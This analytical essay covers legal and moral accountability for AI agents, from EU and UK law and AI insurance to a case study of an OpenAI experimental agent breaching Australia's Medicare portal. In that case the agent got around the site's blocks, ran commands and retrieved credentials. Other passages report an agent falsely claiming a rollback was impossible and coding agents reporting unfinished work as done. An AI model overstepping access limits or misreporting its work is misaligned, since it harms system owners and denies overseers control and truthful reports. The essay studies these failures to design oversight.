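Britain has not followed yet. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, opened a consultation in October 2026 on treating software and AI as products. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the Commission is expected to publish its final report in late 2027, after which the government would decide whether to legislate.

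### What the EU AI Act requires of a supervisor

The EU AI Act regulates how companies build high-risk AI systems and how organisations use them. The pump's agent would probably count as high-risk, because it affects the safety of a medical device that an outside body has to assess before sale.

Article 14 is mainly a duty on the provider, the company that supplies the AI system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the text as amended in July 2026, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable the overseer to:

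- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system in a safe state

The pump in the example falls short on several of these. An engineer who sees only the word "passed" cannot notice or interpret an abnormal calibration. A stop button would not be enough, because suddenly halting a drug that supports a patient's blood pressure could kill the patient. The manufacturer would need to give the engineer the size of each correction, an independent flow reading and a way to return the pump to its last good setting.

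The requirement to keep automation bias in mind is a weak safeguard. Explanations did not remove the bias in Jabbour's experiment with clinicians, so a training slide about over-reliance may change little. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticised the draft for saying little about the overseers' responsibilities. The final article still focuses on what the provider must make possible, and does not specify how many logs one person may review or how many errors they should catch.

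Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use the system. Here the deployer is the hospital, which must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, report serious incidents, and suspend use and alert the provider if the system appears dangerous. It must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, which is short for a hospital that may face a claim years later.

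An engineer with no time to examine the logs, or no power to take a pump out of service, does not meet this article's requirements, whatever her job title. The duties do not apply yet, so regulators have not shown how strictly they will enforce them. The AI Omnibus, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties. The law firm CMS gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review lists medical devices in the second group. CMS attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and to slow progress in setting up national authorities.

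For almost 20 months, then, a company can be strictly liable for a defective AI pump while the AI Act's oversight duties do not yet apply to it. The existing medical device rules still apply during that time, including the manufacturer's duty to report serious incidents.

### What the engineer's approval changes

The engineer's approval may matter a great deal to her employer but make very little difference to the patient. Under the Directive, the makers of a defective product must compensate the patient in full even if a third party's mistake contributed to the harm. They can then try to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law.

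Suppose the manufacturer pays the patient €600,000 in compensation, and a court later decides that the hospital was 30% to blame because nobody checked the flow. In a country that allows the manufacturer to claim against the hospital, it recovers €180,000 from the hospital. It may also recover some of the remaining €420,000 from the software company. The patient does not have to wait for them to settle this.

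The makers have a better defence if the hospital alone caused the problem. If staff ignored clear instructions and calibrated the pump against a broken flow meter, the pump may not have been defective. But the Directive takes foreseeable misuse into account, and its recitals give the example of a machine user who loses concentration. If the only protection against a wrong calibration is an engineer who checks the logs, and she misses an error because she is tired and on her two-hundredth log, the manufacturer could find it hard to argue that her lapse was unforeseeable.

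The approval also affects the hospital's contract with the manufacturer. If the contract required a qualified person to examine each calibration, the manufacturer may argue that the hospital breached it by approving the result with a quick click. The hospital could reply that the manufacturer never supplied the readings needed to examine the calibration properly. Before signing, both sides should agree on who reviews what, how long the review should take and who pays when a reviewed result is still wrong.

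It is also uncertain how a breach of Article 26 will affect a negligence claim. A court may treat the hospital's failure to train its overseer as good evidence of carelessness. But the patient would still have to show that a trained engineer would have caught the error, and even a trained engineer might have missed it when the log showed only "passed".

### Britain's self-driving cars

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals more directly with the supervisor's position. Before a car can drive itself on public roads, the government must authorise it, and a company known as the authorised self-driving entity must take responsibility for how it drives. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who cannot be prosecuted for offences that arise from how the car drives itself, such as speeding or dangerous driving.

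She keeps other duties, such as insuring the car and making sure child passengers wear seat belts. The car can also issue a "transition demand" for her to take over, which must give her enough time to respond. If she doesn't take control by the end of that period, she loses the immunity for what happens next. The law therefore sets the moment when responsibility returns to her, while the hospital's engineer has no such moment defined for him.

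The immunity covers criminal offences. Compensation comes under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which requires a car's insurer to pay people injured in an accident the car causes while driving itself. The insurer can then seek the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. This spares the victim a long technical dispute, although the insurer may refuse or reduce payment in some cases, such as when the owner knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update.

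The scheme is still largely untested. In 2025, the government said it planned to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027. The scheme also depends on features that hospitals lack. Every car must have insurance, and it is usually possible to tell whether a person or the software was driving. On a ward, a pump, a nurse and a prescribing doctor may all contribute to one dose.

### A company that accepts liability for its diagnoses

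The company behind LumineticsCore, an American eye-screening system formerly called IDx-DR, took on liability voluntarily. The system examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised it to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the images. It either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months.

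Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, has said that it accepts liability for the system's diagnoses when clinics use it as intended, and that it carries malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association has similarly argued since 2019 that developers of autonomous clinical AI are best placed to manage liability for misdiagnosis and should accept it. A family doctor with no training in reading retinal images can then offer the test without being liable for a judgement she could not have made.

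The company can make this promise partly because the task is so narrow. The camera, the type of patient and the two possible results are fixed, and a trial has measured the system's error rates. Among 819 patients with analysable results, the system detected 87.2% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. An insurer can use figures like these to price the risk, but it would struggle to do so for an agent that writes new code for each experiment.

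Accepting liability does not mean paying for every mistake. At that detection rate, the system would miss about 13 of every 100 patients with the disease, and the regulator knew this when it authorised the system. A patient whose disease was missed would probably have to show that the system performed worse than it should have, and that earlier treatment would have saved her sight. The clinic also remains responsible for taking usable photographs, testing suitable patients and following up referrals.

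A statute protects the British user-in-charge regardless of the manufacturer's goodwill, while the family doctor's protection depends on the company's contract, its insurance and its staying in business. Before relying on such a promise, a clinic should check whether the company will pay for the clinic's legal defence, how much the insurance covers, and whether it covers claims made after the contract ends.

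### How insurers treat AI errors

None of these arrangements helps an injured person much if the liable company cannot pay. Many older business insurance policies never mention AI, so it is often unclear whether they cover its mistakes. Some insurers have begun to exclude such mistakes explicitly.

Verisk, whose standard wordings many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The exclusions can remove cover for bodily injury, depending on which version an insurer chooses. They might not affect a purpose-built algorithm that scores mammograms, but could easily affect a calibration agent that runs on a language model. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for certain professional and management policies, covering almost any use of AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several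 large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to offer such exclusions. Insurers may not use them in every policy, so a hospital has to read its own.

Insurers particularly worry about one fault causing many claims. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals that use the same agent, and each has a 0.1% chance of a €1 million claim in a year. The insurer expects to pay €1 million a year on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more claims in one year is about one in nine million. If the errors instead come from a faulty update that hits every hospital at once, the average is the same, but each year there is a 0.1% chance of a €1 billion bill, which an insurer with reserves for ordinary years could not pay.

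Other insurers sell dedicated AI cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays legal costs and damages when an AI tool underperforms. According to the Financial Times, it pays only if the tool performs worse than the insurer initially expected. For example, it could pay if a chatbot that used to give correct answers 95% of the time drops to 85%.

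Such a policy might not help the hospital with the faulty pump. If the agent was expected to make one error in 10,000 and makes no more than that, it has not underperformed, even though this error injured someone. The hospital would need cover for the injury itself. Reed Smith advises companies to check their product liability, cyber and technology policies, including exclusions and territorial limits, against the Directive's wider scope. The software company's cover is worth checking too, because the manufacturer may have to pay that company's share as well as its own.

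## Which duties must stay with people, and why?

If a faulty pump injures a patient, insurance and strict liability can provide compensation even when nobody was careless. But the hospital still has to switch off the pump, warn other wards and decide when it is safe to use the pumps again. AI can do much of this work, but a person or an organisation must still be accountable for it.

### The argument for human accountability

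The case for keeping people accountable rests on three premises:

1. When a task can seriously harm others, somebody must be accountable for it.
2. Accountability requires someone who can explain what happened, bear the consequences and make amends.
3. Present AI systems cannot do all of this, while people and organisations can.

It follows that a person or an organisation must be accountable.

The claim that somebody must be accountable is a moral one, and it rests mostly on the position of the people who bear the risk. A hospital patient cannot inspect the pump treating her or choose another. If nobody has to answer to her for an error, she depends on the hospital's goodwill, and the hospital has less reason to prevent the next one. The claim is much weaker for small harms, such as a spoiled school experiment.

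One person should not have to meet every requirement of accountability. After a pump injures a patient, an engineer may explain what went wrong, the chief executive may lose her job and an insurer may pay. The organisation only has to make sure that all of this happens. The patient needs both the payment and the explanation, because she has to get care and wants to know whether the next patient is safe.

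AI systems come closest to meeting the requirement for an explanation. An agent can fluently explain why it changed a setting, but its account may be false. Replit's agent, for example, wrongly told Jason Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Records made by the surrounding software are better evidence. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes a journal of each decision that covers the agent's inputs, the rules in force, its actions and any human override. The paper gives the example of an agent that answers customers' emails but does not test the proposal. The journal also includes the agent's stated reasoning, which deserves less trust than the rest.

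Bearing consequences is harder for a model. A company can retrain or withdraw it, which may prevent a repeat. But the model has no job or savings to lose, and nobody has shown that withdrawal is a loss to it. It also has no money to compensate anyone. Legislators could make it legally responsible for compensation. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they cause. The money would still have to come from makers or owners, who might use the robot's legal status to limit what they pay.

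A company has no feelings either, yet courts can hold it accountable by seizing its assets and questioning its officers. The argument therefore depends more on present laws and institutions than on any theory of consciousness, and it could weaken if they change.

A person can be accountable for a task without performing it. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) separates accountability from authority, which is permission to commit an organisation to something. A chief pharmacist who lets an AI agent make the overnight adjustments is still accountable for them.

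### Is there a responsibility gap?

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody has enough control over some learning machines to deserve the blame for what they do. People normally hold a machine's operator or maker responsible only if that person could control it, which requires some idea of how it will behave. A machine that learns may act on rules that nobody wrote or foresaw. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

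His argument fits some errors better than others. A pharmacist cannot predict which morning an agent will set the balance wrongly, but trials can show that it does so about four times in 1,000. If she puts the agent into service without a second check, she answers for accepting that rate. A gap in responsibility remains when nobody had good reason to expect that kind of error. The victim may still receive compensation under strict liability, although nobody deserves blame.

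Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) denies that technology creates a gap in responsibility. It argues that moral responsibility is a flexible practice, which people can extend to new technologies. Tigard is right that a hospital can question the supplier, restrict the AI agent and change its own procedures without first finding someone to blame. But correcting the agent does not make anyone owe an injured patient an apology or compensation.

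John Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist and welcomes some of them. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he considers decisions in which no choice satisfies every moral demand. Suppose two patients need the last intensive-care bed. Whoever chooses between them may feel guilty for years. Letting a machine choose could spare people this burden, provided that nobody insists on blaming a person for the choice.

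This is a serious argument about tragic choices, but it offers little support for responsibility gaps in calibration, where there is usually a right answer and a wrong dose is a mistake. Even in the hospital bed case, someone has to choose the rule the machine follows. Sparing staff the guilt might also relieve managers of the pressure to provide more beds.

A more practical reply is that holding organisations liable is enough, without a person overseeing every automated decision. Nobody approves each change an automated insulin system makes, and requiring approval would make the treatment worse. Strict liability gives the maker a reason to build a safe system whether or not anyone monitors it.

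The reply is convincing for individual cycles of routine work, but liability mostly takes effect after the harm, and a rich company may treat damages as a running cost. The threat of a claim does not ensure that anyone in the company can stop the system at 3 a.m. or knows whom to warn. An organisation still needs named people for these duties, even if none of them watches every step.

### The moral crumple zone

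Naming a person as accountable can also protect everyone else from blame. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how a person can take the blame when an automated system fails, even though she had little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand with unreliable readings. Elish argues that public accounts focused more on the pilots' errors and less on how automation had contributed to them.

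The hospital engineer who approves 200 pump logs is in a similar position, because her signature makes her look in charge of results she cannot check. Jarmak's rule of assigning responsibility only where control exists is a good way to avoid this. The rule also applies in reverse, so an engineer who had a clear alarm, enough time and a working stop button cannot excuse herself by calling the system complex.

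### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a test of whether people have enough control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They were writing partly about autonomous weapons, but the test applies more widely. It has two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
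- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in its design or use understands what the system can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. QuEra's relock program does well on the tracking condition because it checks the absolute wavelength, which is what its engineers care about. An agent that uses a damaged weight to adjust a balance to read 100.00 does badly, because the pharmacy cares about the dose rather than the number on the display.

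Tracing fails when knowledge and responsibility belong to different people. For example, the supplier's engineer may know the agent's weaknesses but never expect to face a patient, while the chief pharmacist, who expects to answer to patients, has not seen the test results. The pharmacy could fix this by refusing to buy the agent until the supplier hands over the results and explains them.

The tracking condition does not settle whose reasons should count. For example, a manager may want calibration done faster, while a nurse may want it done more cautiously. Somebody has to decide this before the system starts work.

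### Seven duties

The table divides the work into seven duties. Job titles will vary, but each duty needs a named person with enough authority, knowledge and time to carry it out.

| Duty | What AI can do | Who answers | Power, knowledge and time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting scope | List the systems within reach and propose permissions | The manager who owns the service | Power to refuse the project, knowledge of who could be hurt, time before access begins |
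| Setting acceptance criteria | Suggest thresholds and calculate how many trials they need | The senior expert in the task | Power to fail the system, knowledge of what its errors cost, time for trials |
| Authorising release | Collect the evidence and compare it with the criteria | A named senior officer | A veto that blocks the launch, knowledge of the failures in testing, time to question them |
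| Stopping the system | Detect trouble and trigger a stop | The person on duty, and the designer of any automatic stop | A control that the agent cannot disable, knowledge of the safe state, a response faster than the harm |
| Restoring it | Find the last good state and run the rollback | The engineer on call | Access to backups, knowledge of what relied on the bad state, time to check the result |
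| Informing and compensating those affected | Trace them, draft notices and estimate losses | The head of the organisation | Authority to disclose and to pay, knowledge of whom to contact, a short deadline |
| Authorising restart | Repeat the tests on the repaired system | The officer who authorised release | Power to keep the system off, knowledge of the cause, time to test the repair |

People should decide scope and acceptance criteria themselves, because these decisions determine how much risk others bear. A model can calculate how many trials would rule out a given silent-error rate, but the calculation doesn't show whether patients should face that rate. Managers who let the model choose have still made a choice on the patients' behalf, but have put less thought into it.

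An agent's report that it has finished is a poor basis for authorising release. Jarmak describes a set of 1,750 runs by coding agents in which one model submitted work in all its trials but, according to an external check, solved the task in only 44% of them. The officer also needs a real veto. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, where the software can proceed after a person has rejected the work, from an effective gate, where a rejection blocks it. An organisation can find out which it has by rejecting a harmless test item and checking whether the item still goes ahead.

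Even a careful officer may lack the information she needs. Hill describes a chain in which an analyst writes a sound report, an AI system summarises it accurately and a manager turns the summary into a briefing. Even when each does a competent job, the analyst's doubts can get lost, which Hill calls qualification attrition. The paper offers a theory without data, but the problem is easy to recognise. A simple precaution is to have the testers write the known failures and open questions on the release form, where the officer has to read them before she signs.

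Stopping a system is the duty that people can most safely hand to a machine, because an interlock can react faster than any person. The designers are then accountable for the choice of safe state and the speed of the response. Restoration can also be largely automatic if the agent cannot damage what it relies on. Jarmak advises keeping the recovery path outside the "failure domain", which is everything that a single fault can affect. In a database incident she discusses, an agent could reach both the working data and the recovery data.

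AI can help find the people an error has affected, and the Australian case shows how much work that can involve. The head of the organisation should set the rule for telling them in advance, because disclosure may expose the organisation to claims and embarrassment, and staff lower down may hesitate to make that decision alone.

A restart should be at least as hard to authorise as the original release. In Weber and Taneja's scheme, an agent that has lost autonomy must meet the full promotion criteria again and obtain a new human authorisation. They also distinguish three reasons an agent's measured quality may fall: the agent has become worse, the experts have changed how they work, or the standard has changed. Restoring old settings might help only if the agent itself has become worse, so whoever authorises the restart needs to know the cause.

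### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. Nobody has reported direct harm to patients, but the case is a useful test of the seven duties because two large organisations had to deal with a failure that neither noticed when it happened.

Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked an experimental internal model to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model was supposed to use published statistics. When it had trouble finding them, it got into the server behind a portal that the agency Services Australia runs. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), it ran commands, retrieved internal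 files and wrote its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen anyone's medical records.

*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an article in the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, reconstructs the following months from documents tabled in parliament. The agent entered the portal early on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California.

| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
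|---|---|---|
| From the break-in until OpenAI's security team had recorded it | 19 June to 12 August | up to 54 days |
| From that record until OpenAI notified Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | at least 29 days |
| From the notice until the agency took the portal offline | 10 to 15 September | 5 days |

#### Scope, criteria and release

OpenAI's first failure was in setting the model's scope. The model lacked the full safeguards of the company's public products, yet it could reach live government websites. It was expected to use only published statistics, but no hard limit enforced this. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says the site blocked the agent, which then found a way around the blocks. This is a failure of tracking, since the agent pursued its question but did not respect the reasons for the blocks.

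OpenAI can answer for its decision to give an experimental model internet access with reduced safeguards, even if no engineer deserves blame for the particular attack. The company might claim a responsibility gap, because probably nobody there could have predicted that a question about skin medicines would end in a break-in at Medicare. But it could have restricted the network or watched the run, and it has since strengthened both kinds of control.

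The case also shows that acceptance criteria need to cover how an agent gets its result. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026), the AI evaluation expert Rebecca Johnson argues that tests should examine an agent's methods as well as whether it completes its task. A test that checked only the spending figure would pass an agent that had stolen it.

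A training run that can send commands to other people's computers affects the public just as a finished product does. OpenAI should therefore have treated internet access as a release and required a named officer to approve it, even though the model was never meant for public release.

#### Stopping and restoring

Nobody stopped the agent during the break-in. OpenAI discovered the breach only later, in a review it began after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Services Australia had not noticed it. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without his company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

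The agency's response after the notice was slow but reasonable. Its staff saw the email the next afternoon, tested the vulnerability after the weekend and took the portal offline the day they confirmed it. National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access* reports that the government has since closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems. This is better than restoring the old portal, which was outdated and would have had the same weaknesses.

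#### Informing those affected

OpenAI most clearly failed in its duty to inform. It knew about the break-in for at least 29 days before it told anyone in the Australian government, and then it wrote to an address meant for security tips from the public. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he adds that staff saw the matter as technical and looked for technical contacts.

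Waiting for the facts has some merit, because a mistaken warning can make an agency close a service unnecessarily. But Services Australia held much of the missing evidence in its own logs, and the delay left the vulnerability open to anyone else who found it. A short message in August, marked as incomplete, would have let the agency investigate and protect the server at the same time. Kwon now accepts this and says OpenAI will notify affected parties even before it fully understands an incident.

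The notice was also less accurate than it should have been. The email of 10 September said OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials, the passwords or keys that let someone into a system. Later that month, according to IT-Online, the company said the model had retrieved some credentials. A briefing for the responsible minister had said there was no evidence of access to "credentials or data", although the email had mentioned internal program files and settings. The briefing's omission resembles the loss of qualifications that Hill describes, but some of the wrong reassurance came from OpenAI's email.

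The government was also slow to pass on the news, which took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute. Investigators looking for a culprit could blame whoever checked the public inbox, where the email sat unread for almost 36 hours. That would make this person a moral crumple zone, because those hours were less than 2% of the time between the break-in and the portal's closure.

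OpenAI has since been searching for other victims. Information Age reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of similar incidents. Its AI models are helping to review about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of over US$500,000 a day. Here AI performs part of a duty for which the company remains accountable.

#### Who has borne the consequences?

OpenAI has offered a partial explanation and some amends. It apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and has offered the affected agencies technical support. At the hearing, Kwon called the company's response "not good enough". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) notes that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, declined to appear.

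OpenAI has faced few legal consequences. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that the company was not expected to face a penalty. In November the government announced plans for a regulator that could punish companies for failing to report incidents rapidly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that a government-commissioned review also suggested a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. If enacted, these proposals would help most with the duty to inform, where a company's wish to avoid embarrassment conflicts with the interests of those affected.

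#### Restarting with better alarms

The portal will not reopen, so the restart that matters is OpenAI's training of models with internet access. Kwon told the hearing that the company now monitors such training in real time and that an alarm sounds if a model uses the internet in an unintended way. OpenAI could therefore tell New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, as KBC reports, compared with 83 days in the Medicare case. But the second hack apparently happened while the new monitoring was running. Whoever authorises further training should ask for evidence that the controls can prevent a break-in as well as report it.
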